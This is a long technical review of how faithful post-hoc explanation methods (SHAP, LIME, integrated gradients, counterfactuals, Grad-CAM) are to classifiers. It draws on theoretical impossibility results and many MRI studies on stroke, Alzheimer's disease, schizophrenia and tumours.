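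The other example, for integrated gradients on photographs, gives an insertion area of 0.74 and a max-sensitivity of 0.18, so it meets the full requirement. But readers cannot tell whether 0.74 is good, because the checklist does not require authors to report the score of a random ranking on their own images. It also does not explicitly require them to report the replacement value they used in the faithfulness test, although that choice alone can change which method scores best.

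## What does a high fidelity score leave unproved?

Suppose a study follows the whole checklist and reports that a surrogate agrees with the classifier on 99% of test inputs, or that a heat map does far better than a random ranking. Even if the result is correct, readers can draw conclusions from it that don't follow.

### Inputs outside the sample

A fidelity score measures only how well an explanation agrees with the classifier on the inputs used to calculate it. For example, suppose the classifier that outputs "wolf" for any picture with snow or pine trees is tested on 500 photographs in which pine trees appear only with snow. The surrogate "wolf if there is snow" agrees with it every time. The surrogate always disagrees with the classifier on summer photographs of pine forests, but the 500 results would not reveal this. A dishonest provider can also build a classifier that behaves differently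 on test inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that cover this and other kinds of manipulation.

A local explanation may have hardly any real inputs to test it on. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that should match the original one inside that region. The "local loss" is the probability that the two classifiers disagree on an input from the region. An auditor has to estimate this loss without running the original classifier on inputs of their own choice. The auditor might be a group of job applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they received.

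Suppose one applicant in 1,000 falls inside a given region. A sample of 10,000 applicants will include about ten of them. Even if the explanation is right for all ten, it could still be wrong for a quarter of the people the region covers. An explanation with a true error rate of 26% would be right ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't remove the auditor's problem. In the worst case, the number of inputs an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region, and that share can be tiny when there are many features. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere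 either disagrees with the classifier on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or applies to at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.

Anyone who can run the classifier can, like LIME, generate as many inputs in the region as they want. The score then measures how well the explanation matches the classifier on artificial inputs, and the match may be worse on real ones.

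### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) agrees with Ribeiro and colleagues that only a full description of a classifier could be completely faithful to it. Rudin adds that anyone who had such a description could use it in place of the classifier, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are right 90% of the time, users can't tell whether a particular explanation is among the 10% that are wrong, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the classifier. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted whether someone would be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use.

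The argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for a complicated classifier on every input. But an explanation can leave things out without being false. In the CLEAR example, it was true that the patient's diagnosis would flip if glucose fell to −1.08, although this describes very little of the network's behaviour.

An approximation can also be good enough for a purpose if its error and range are known. For example, the tangent to *x²* at *x* = 1 is within 0.01 of the curve for *x* between 0.9 and 1.1. If a classifier scores loan applicants by *x²* and requires a score of 1.5 for approval, the classifier and the tangent both reject every applicant in that range.

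An overall agreement of 90% doesn't show where the errors are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose an error threshold and measure the share of inputs whose local loss, the fraction of the explanation's region where it is wrong, reaches that threshold. Suppose one explainer gives every input an explanation that is wrong for 10% of its region. Another gives 90% of inputs a perfect explanation and the rest one that is wrong throughout its region. Both have an average loss of 10%. None of the first explainer's explanations reach a threshold of 20%, but 10% of the second's do. If the threshold is 5%, all of the first explainer's explanations reach it, and the second's share is still 10%. Which explainer is better depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

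Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a classifier's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's results, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. Because of these correlations, closer agreement between the linear model and COMPAS on real defendants would not show whether COMPAS uses race. An auditor with access to the system could check whether race is an input and, if it is, whether changing race alone changes the output.

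### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't tell a user

An applicant who knows how much income contributed to a loan decision may still not know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients are not a reliable way to answer such questions for most complex models.

Two classifiers can get the same explanation for an input but respond differently when that input changes slightly. For example, suppose two classifiers use a single feature, *x*, and their scores are *x²* and 3*x* − 2*x²*. Both scores are 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1. With *x* = 0 as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give the feature a contribution of 1 at *x* = 1 for both classifiers. But if *x* rises to 1.1, the first score rises to 1.21 and the second falls to 0.88.

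A fidelity test that removes the feature would not reveal the difference. Setting *x* to 0 lowers both scores by exactly 1, as the contribution predicts, so the infidelity for that removal is zero in both cases. But the applicant still can't tell from the explanation which way a small change in *x* would move the score.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
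- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

A user then has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the probability of answering "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity the probability of answering "falls" when it falls, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

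specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based only on the attribution can beat these guesses. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both, because its behaviour further from the input can be chosen to produce that value.

This is a worst case, and the explanations might do better on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because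 each feature was a single pixel, and few people read a heat map pixel by pixel.

Researchers can get around the theorem in several ways. If the model is linear, the attributions show how it responds to changes. A gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger ones, a researcher can run the classifier on many changed inputs, much as CLEAR does to find the actual flip. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels contain a watermark, and about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. However, it requires a known limit on how steeply the score can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

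An explanation that just repeats the classifier's output is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to the prediction. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, meaning that set's ability to fit random labels. SHAP's contributions are not informative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, but they can be if the depth has a known limit. An anchor with a precision below 100% is also not informative when the tree could have any depth, because the anchor's exceptions could be anywhere in the region it covers.

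A stated range can help here too. To be informative, a gradient needs a limit on how fast the slope can change, but that limit has to hold only within a stated radius of the input. This supports the reply to Rudin, but someone still has to establish that the limit holds within that radius.

### A feature that carries no sign of the disease

Even if an explanation describes the classifier correctly, it may mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example with two measurements. The first, *x*₁, is a signal plus noise, where the signal is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The second, *x*₂, is the same noise without the signal. Here are four possible patients:

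| Patient | Noise | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Ill | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

*x*₁ alone is unreliable, because one healthy patient has a higher value than one of the ill patients. *x*₂ alone is useless, because its values are the same for ill and healthy patients. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ always separates ill from healthy patients, so the best classifier gives *x*₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of *x*₁. If the noise were three times as strong in the first measurement, the best classifier would be *x*₁ − 3*x*₂, with the larger weight on *x*₂.

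Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a classifier may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age was important to the classifier could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

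Wilming and colleagues calculated what several methods would do when the noise in the two measurements is correlated but not identical. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all assigned importance to *x*₂, as did pixel-flipping, which researchers use to measure fidelity. This is the correct result for a fidelity test, because an explanation that left out *x*₂ would misdescribe the classifier. Setting *x*₂ to 0 for the first healthy patient in the table changes the classifier's output from −1 to 2, so the patient is classified as ill.

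The methods that gave *x*₂ no importance also use the statistics of the data. One of them, Pattern, calculates how each feature varies with the classifier's output. In the table, the output is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, regardless of the noise. The output therefore does not vary with *x*₂, so Pattern gives *x*₂ a value of zero.

Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their paper, argue that such results mislead users because researchers design explanation methods without first defining the problem. They want researchers to start by finding out what users need to know and turning that into formal requirements. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers before improving other qualities such as robustness. A developer may want to know which inputs the model uses, so they can drop the others. A doctor may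 want to know whether a diagnosis rests on something biologically relevant. In the example, *x*₂ belongs in the developer's answer but could mislead the doctor.

Using understandable models, as Rudin prefers, doesn't solve this problem. The formula *x*₁ − *x*₂ is very simple, but a reader could still mistake *x*₂ for a sign of the disease.

One can reply that the explanation is faithful and the reader's inference is wrong. The classifier uses *x*₂, but that doesn't show that *x*₂ is related to the disease. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, make a similar distinction when comparing two versions of SHAP. One fills in absent features without regard to the features that are present, while the other uses values that usually occur alongside them.

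In a test on loan records, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's most important features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the first version chose the features. They then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version found more of the 40. But it also gave importance to body mass index in a model of mortality that did not use it. They therefore recommend the first version for explaining a model and the second for learning about biology. Wilming and colleagues found that both versions can give importance to *x*₂, so neither solves the suppressor problem.

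The reply is right about fidelity, but it does not answer all of Haufe and colleagues' criticism. Researchers also promote explanation methods as a way to discover unknown links between variables, which depends on the inference that suppressors make unsafe. It is unclear how often this causes errors in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field concerned.

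### Counterfactuals without support in the training data

A counterfactual can also be true of the classifier but have no basis in real cases. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the counterfactual's class. In one illustration, they combined three decision trees trained on red and blue points. The resulting classifier was 98% accurate on new points, but it labelled a small pocket inside the blue area red, although no red training point lay there. A counterfactual from this pocket does change the classification, so it would pass a fidelity test.

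Laugel and colleagues looked for such pockets in five combinations of dataset and classifier. Depending on the combination, between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The share was highest for a classifier that predicted reoffending from criminal records.

Explanation methods may not choose unjustified counterfactuals that often. The researchers tested three methods, including a modified version of LORE, on cases where more than about a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Of the counterfactuals the methods returned, 94% to 98% were justified on the criminal records, but only 63% to 70% were justified on the Iris flower data.

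A doctor comparing a patient with known cases would learn little from an unjustified counterfactual. An auditor might still want to see it, for the same reason that Kelly and colleagues want to see medically meaningless edits that change a diagnosis.

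## Why is fidelity hard to assess on MRI data?

In their 2023 stroke study, White and colleagues noted that explanation methods often highlight different regions as important to the same classifier. They said more work was needed to assess the fidelity of these methods on MRI data. Their study illustrates several of the difficulties.

### The stroke study

The researchers had MRI scans and clinical records from 758 English-speaking stroke survivors. They wanted to predict how well each person could describe a picture aloud, months or years after the stroke. They classed the 34% who scored below 60 as aphasic, meaning that their language was impaired.

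A three-dimensional network has millions of parameters, which is a lot to train on so few patients. For most of their models, the researchers therefore trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two-dimensional images. They made each image by laying 64 horizontal slices of a brain side by side and shrinking the result to 256 by 256 pixels.

They also adapted CLEAR Image for brain scans. The segments were 116 regions from an atlas, a standard map of the brain's named parts. The replacements came from a real scan that the network scored low, rather than from a generator. The method made more than 1,000 altered versions of each scan.

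The researchers averaged each region's importance over 100 predictions. The top 12 regions were all in the left hemisphere, which contains the regions most relevant to aphasia. They then trained new networks on pictures that showed only the top regions. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' accuracies) was 0.811 with eight regions and 0.807 with whole scans. Their best model combined seven regions with symbols for three clinical measurements and reached 0.854.

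This helps with prediction, but it is weak evidence of fidelity. Like a keep-and-retrain test, it shows only that a new network can learn from the chosen regions. The study did not compare them with randomly chosen regions. The chosen regions also kept their full resolution, while the whole scans were shrunk. The only direct evidence of fidelity is the set of errors for one patient's scan, mentioned earlier.

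### No correct map to compare with

Anyone can see whether a heat map for "castle" marks the turrets. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that judging a map of a brain scan takes years of medical training. Even then, the expert is judging whether the map is plausible, not whether it matches what the classifier does. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that researchers can nearly always find a paper that supports whatever regions their map highlights.

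For some disorders, experts don't know what a correct saliency map should look like. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger, 2026) describes the brain changes in schizophrenia as subtle, widely distributed and still under investigation.

Fidelity seems easier to assess for Alzheimer's disease, because some people have scans from before and after they developed it. Munroe and colleagues describe several studies that subtracted one scan from the other to map the damage and then compared explanations with the map, but this only tests localisation.

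A possible workaround is to have a network predict something with a known location in the brain. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) gives the example of a corrected measure of the area of the orbital gyrus, a fold at the front of the brain. SmoothGrad's maps consistently marked that fold. This tests faithfulness if the network can't predict the area from other parts of the brain.

### Different tissue with the same information

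A stroke usually damages several neighbouring regions at once, including some that have nothing to do with language. White and colleagues' results show how much the information overlaps. They trained the same kind of network on different parts of the scans, without any clinical measurements:

| What the network saw | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole brain, in 64 slices | 0.807 |
| Eight grey-matter regions | 0.811 |
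| Three white-matter tracts | 0.803 |

Grey matter contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, and white matter contains the fibres that connect them. The grey-matter regions included some white-matter voxels, so the two sets were not completely separate, but either set was about as useful as the whole brain. A classifier trained on the whole brain could have learned to use both, and its score might then hardly fall when a researcher removes one, as with the two-spot scan.

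Correlations between features affect many explanation methods. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) lists this as a limitation of occlusion, which ignores connections between regions. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add that researchers don't always know how explanation methods behave when features are correlated.

### No neutral replacement for brain tissue

*Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues, 2020) argues that covering part of a brain scan can look like the disease, whereas covering part of a photograph of a dog doesn't turn the dog into a cat. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and blacking out part of a healthy brain also reduces the visible tissue. If the classifier then outputs "Alzheimer's", it may be responding correctly to what looks like a shrunken brain, so the change in the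 score doesn't show that the covered tissue was important to the original decision.

Choosing a more natural brightness is difficult because MRI brightness has no fixed scale. Nigri and colleagues note that the same part of the same person's brain can have different brightness values in two scans from the same machine with the same settings. Researchers therefore rescale each scan before training. Jelitzki and colleagues, for instance, removed the most extreme values and rescaled the rest to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, zero is halfway between the darkest and brightest values, so setting voxels to zero to "remove" them would turn them mid-grey.

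The problem is smaller when voxel values have a medical meaning. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks for medical image classification* (2019) used maps in which each voxel gives the probability of grey matter, and trained a mask that raised these values until the network no longer classified patients as having Alzheimer's disease. The mask thus showed where grey matter would have to be restored to change the network's output. This works for a disease that destroys grey matter, but not for one that shows up as, say, a bright lesion.

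### Large scans and small samples

Nigri and colleagues' scans measured 100 voxels on each side, a million in total. If a researcher covers one cube of 10 by 10 by 10 voxels at a time, without overlaps, the classifier has to run 1,000 times per scan. If the cube moves by one voxel at a time, the classifier has to run 91³ times, or about 754,000. For a flat picture of 100 by 100 pixels, covered by 10 by 10 squares, the figures are 100 and 8,281. Researchers can skip positions to save time, but the map becomes coarser.

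Grouping voxels reduces the number of runs, but there are still too many combinations to test them all. An atlas with 116 regions has 6,670 pairs of regions and about 7.2 million sets of four. CLEAR Image could try every set of up to four segments on X-rays, but several thousand altered versions of a brain scan would cover only a tiny share of the sets of four regions. *Brain3D* (2026), which presents a system that writes reports on brain scans, applied LIME to blocks of similar voxels. It calls the analysis exploratory and acknowledges LIME's known limitations with so many dimensions.

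Partly for these reasons, fidelity tests have often used two-dimensional images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that a recent medical study of explanations for vision transformers covered only two methods and only two-dimensional images. In September 2026, it reported that a comprehensive evaluation on three-dimensional scans was still lacking.

Having few patients is a separate problem. Jelitzki and colleagues had 192 people, and for some networks a group had as few as 17 correctly classified scans to explain. If an explanation method passed a fidelity test on 14 of 17 scans, the pass rate would be 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 96%, so the method could be wrong almost half the time or nearly always right. Small datasets also make it easier for a network to memorise its training scans, which Jelitzki and colleagues suspect explains some of their stranger maps.

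### The same accuracy with a different map

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained the same Alzheimer's network five times on grey-matter maps. Its performance did not change between runs, but the optimised mask highlighted different regions. The researchers had already checked that the mask method was stable, so they concluded that the networks differed.

Overlapping information could explain why maps differ between training runs. If damage to the left and right hippocampus is equally informative, one run may produce a network that relies on the left and another a network that relies on the right. The two maps could then differ and each be faithful to its own network. A fidelity figure therefore applies to one trained network, and researchers have to measure it again after retraining.

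A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. Fabian Eitel and Kerstin Ritter trained an Alzheimer's network ten times and compared the maps from four explanation methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation gave the most consistent maps. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that the experiment assumes the ten networks work in the same way. They also point out that guided backpropagation's consistency fits with its failure in a sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, where its maps hardly changed when the network's parameters did.

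Munroe and colleagues recommend averaging explanations over several training runs. This may help someone looking for signs of a disease, but the average map can be wrong about the individual networks. If one network uses the left hippocampus and another the right, the map marks both, although each network uses only one.

### Removing whole regions

Brain scans have an advantage over photographs because researchers can shift, rotate and stretch them so that the same structures are in roughly the same place in every scan. They can then remove a named region, such as the hippocampus, from every scan instead of sliding a cube across each one.

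*Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2018) compared this "brain area occlusion" with ordinary occlusion and two gradient methods. According to Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, removing whole areas gave less scattered maps than ordinary occlusion, and the results agreed with the medical literature. The two gradient methods gave similar maps, while the maps from brain area occlusion differed from those of all the other methods. The researchers advised against trusting a single map and suggested testing methods on simulated data where the location of the differences is known.

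Alignment also makes it possible to test a region's importance across a whole group. Munroe and colleagues describe an autism study in which researchers removed one atlas region from all the scans and compared the classifier's scores for autistic people with those for controls. They considered the region important if the two sets of scores became significantly more alike. This test gives more information about the classifier's general behaviour than a single map does, but it can't show whether the region mattered for a particular person.

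Removing a whole region takes out neighbouring voxels that carry the same information, but not the matching region in the other hemisphere, and it leaves a larger hole than removing a small cube would. The result can also depend on the atlas. In another autism study covered by Munroe and colleagues, the important features changed with how finely the atlas divided the brain.

### The swap test

Nigri and colleagues used alignment to avoid holes altogether. Their swap test explains a scan in four steps:

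1. It picks a reference scan from the opposite class that the network has classified correctly. For a scan classified as Alzheimer's, the reference is a healthy brain.
2. It copies a small cube from the scan being explained into the same place in the reference.
3. It runs the network on the combined scan and records the probability of Alzheimer's disease. It repeats this for every cube.
4. It does the same with several other references and averages the results, so that the map depends less on one person's anatomy.

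The swap test asks a different question from occlusion. The two-spot scan shows the difference. Occlusion covers spot A in the patient's scan, while the swap test copies spot A into a healthy scan. The table gives the size of the change in the score:

| Classifier | Cover A in the patient's scan | Copy A into a healthy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Either spot is enough | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both spots are needed | 0.8 | 0 |

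The swap test finds parts that can change the score on their own, so it can detect duplicated evidence that occlusion misses, but it would miss evidence that counts only in combination. The adapted CLEAR Image swaps in the other direction, putting regions from the contrast scan into the patient's scan, and it tries combinations of regions.

Nigri and colleagues compared the swap test with occlusion on several networks that distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, using two checks that Munroe and colleagues explain. The first check measured how much the maps changed when 50 scans were slightly altered. The second used a reversed map, made by swapping or covering everything except each cube. If a cube matters, changing only that cube and changing everything else should have opposite effects, so the original and reversed maps should have a strong negative correlation. The swap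 test passed both checks consistently. Occlusion failed the first and gave inconclusive results on the second.

The first check measures stability. The second is closer to a fidelity test because it uses the network's responses to new images. But it compares each method with its own reversed version, so occlusion may have done badly because of the large black areas in its reversed images. Testing both maps with the same replacement tissue would have been fairer.

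Copying real tissue into a scan doesn't guarantee a realistic result either. The alignment that Nigri and colleagues used doesn't deform the brain, so the folds in a copied cube may not line up with those around it. In a stroke patient's scan, the edge of a cube or an atlas region could also cut through a lesion. Smaller cubes give a more detailed map, but the researchers found that they also make it noisier.

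### How often researchers tested fidelity

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues reviewed the studies that had compared explanation methods on brain scans. Layer-wise relevance propagation was compared most often and came out best each time, but they were not convinced. One study compared it only with guided backpropagation, another judged the maps by eye, and the third was Eitel and Ritter's retraining experiment. The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation also gives the same result as gradient × input on many common networks.

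They concluded that there were too few studies, some of them flawed, to say which method was best. They suggested starting with plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are fast, widely used and need few settings. This advice is practical and has little to do with which method is more faithful.

Munroe and colleagues' review covered 75 neuroimaging studies, including some that used networks designed to be interpretable. In 26 studies, the researchers did not validate their explanations, and in 31 they validated them only qualitatively, for example by comparing the highlighted regions with earlier findings. In the other 18, they compared the explanations numerically with a reference such as a tumour outline, a map of disease damage or patients' scores on a cognitive test. These comparisons measure how well an explanation fits the biology.

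Tests of the classifier's response were much rarer. The review's table lists only Nigri and colleagues as testing "selectivity", which is whether removing the highlighted regions changes the prediction most. The text describes one more test, in which researchers painted healthy-looking tissue over multiple sclerosis lesions and measured how much the explanation changed. This does not directly show whether the classifier's score depended on the lesions. Of the 75 studies, 62 did not test robustness.

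### Do recent MRI studies report fidelity?

In a schizophrenia study published in June 2026, Jelitzki and colleagues trained seven networks whose accuracies did not differ significantly and explained them with Grad-CAM. They judged the maps by how much of the highlighting fell inside the brain and where its centre was, but did not report a fidelity figure. They rejected four networks for highlighting too much outside the brain and a fifth because its maps for patients and controls had similar centres. Even for the remaining two, the 1% of voxels that best separated patients from controls in one network did not overlap with the 1% in the other.

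They took the rejected maps to mean that some networks based their decisions mainly on areas outside the brain. But they had removed the skull and other tissue from the scans before training, so there was little outside the brain to use. The networks may have relied on the brain's outline, or Grad-CAM's coarse maps may have been wrong. Changing the background and rerunning the networks would have been a first step towards finding out.

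Raeisadigh, Müller and Hedjoudje (2026), in *Interpretable Multimodal MRI–Clinical Fusion for Functional Outcome Prediction After Acute Ischemic Stroke*, do not report fidelity either. They predicted how well 66 patients would recover within three months of a stroke. Their maps show where one feature inside the image network responded, and they warn readers not to treat the maps as evidence of cause. Such a map could describe only part of the decision in any case. Clinical data alone gave an AUC of 0.899, while single types of scan gave 0.675 to 0.719. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient from one class above one from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.)

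Other recent work has used numerical checks that don't measure fidelity. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) compared heat maps with tumour outlines drawn by experts. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of the images. It also replaced learned parameters, as in Adebayo and colleagues' check, and found that the maps depended on them. Neither result shows whether the classifiers' predictions depended on the highlighted areas.

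In *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026), Grad-CAM's maps for one model had a bright spot at the same edge of the image for nearly every type of scan. The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, but acknowledged that they could not confirm this from the maps. Because the spot was in the same place across those scans, they could have tested this by swapping that edge between scans from different classes and checking whether the predictions changed.

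## What have fidelity tests on MRI classifiers found?

Some researchers have tested explanations of MRI classifiers by removing parts of a scan in the order given by a heat map and rerunning the classifier. Others have used planted ground truth, controlling what the classifier can rely on and checking whether the heat map highlights it. The two approaches have led to quite different opinions of the same explanation methods.

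### Breast scans and the choice of mask

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven ways of drawing heat maps for three-dimensional breast scans. They used a public collection of 1,022 scans, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer on 792 of the scans and tested the heat maps on 116 others. The classifier's accuracy on those 116 was only 0.57, but it was better at telling malignant scans from the rest, with an AUC of 0.81.

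The researchers drew deletion curves by removing patches in four ways, in steps of 5%. After rescaling brightness to an average of zero, they replaced patches with "black" (−10) in the first method and "white" (10) in the second, both outside the range of the test scans. The third method used the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth was attention masking, which takes a patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table shows the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better.

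| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights across the transformer's layers and uses gradients to adapt them to one class. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

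With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead over random was 0.176. The classifier, scans and heat maps were the same in both tests, so the black patches must have hidden a real difference. All the areas in the black-patch column are close to one third. A classifier that gave every scan the same output would average one third over the three classes, so a few black patches may have been enough to stop this one responding to the rest of the scan.

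Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods in all four columns, with very similar scores. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but these figures support a weaker conclusion. The distance from the random order changed much more than the ranking did. Filling patches with the darkest value in the scan gave Grad-CAM a lead of 0.153, which suggests that the extreme brightness values caused most of the problem.

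Two of the seven methods show only attention weights, so they produce the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the others, the researchers averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from explaining one class at a time. However, averaging may also have degraded the maps, and the researchers do not claim that it is the best way to compare the methods.

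The classifier's low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but a more accurate classifier might use different parts of the scan, and the same explanation methods might not do best on it.

### Maps that move onto the tumour

In a study from October 2026, a change in training made heat maps overlap more with brain tumours without making them consistently more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They trained one set of networks in the ordinary way and another with the added goal that Grad-CAM's map of a flipped or cropped slice should match the original slice's map after the same flip or crop. The training did not use radiologists' tumour outlines.

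| Measure | Better | Ordinary training | Training with the additional goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices with the map's brightest point inside the tumour | Higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's importance inside the tumour | Higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The first two rows measure localisation and the other three measure fidelity. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same, but the changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients used to test the networks. Akter and colleagues used only one random seed, so a different training run might also change the result.

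The two kinds of training also produced different networks, so the fidelity figures are hard to compare without a random-ranking baseline for each network.

The results by tumour type show that localisation and fidelity measures can diverge widely. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary networks were right 94.9% of the time, but only 3.2% of the maps' importance lay inside the tumour. Yet these maps had the best deletion area (0.07) and the best IROF (0.91) of the three tumour types.

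The networks may have recognised pituitary tumours from their surroundings, in which case a map that marks the surroundings could be faithful. Earlier research showed that this dataset is biased, because one can predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour, including the choice of slice.

It is also possible that the networks stopped predicting a pituitary tumour whenever a slice was damaged. The insertion area for these tumours was only 0.43, so the score stayed low while much of the slice was missing. Meningiomas, another of the three types, had the opposite pattern, with an insertion area of 0.96 and a poor deletion area of 0.69. This is consistent with the networks tending to label damaged slices as meningiomas, whatever the heat maps showed.

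Earlier work on tumour scans sometimes used the word "fidelity" for localisation. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) ranked five methods by "human explanation fidelity", meaning agreement with a radiologist's outline. They measured this with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two regions divided by the sum of their areas. ReX, which looks for a part of the image sufficient for the classification, scored 0.42. Grad-CAM scored 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10.

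Blake and colleagues report that the pixels in each explanation were enough on their own for the classifier to detect a tumour. They turned the maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and RISE into regions by adding pixels, starting with the most important, until the classifier detected a tumour. The regions were therefore all sufficient, even though their overlap with the tumour varied widely. A low Dice coefficient, which indicates little overlap, could mean that a region missed the tumour or was much larger than it, but neither would show that the explanation was unfaithful.

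### Methods that compare a scan with a reference

*Evaluating the Fidelity of Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2025) reports a similar removal test on brain scans. The network's score for Alzheimer's disease fell most steeply when the changes to a scan followed the maps from integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a scan with that for a reference image, and traces the difference back to the voxels. Integrated gradients also needs a reference image, and the paper stresses how much its choice matters.

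These methods also did well on functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks to identify what people were doing, seeing or feeling, using maps of each voxel's estimated response. The networks identified five kinds of movement with 96.2% accuracy and four kinds of picture with 77.8% accuracy. They distinguished heat on the forearm from a reminder of a break-up with 89.3% accuracy.

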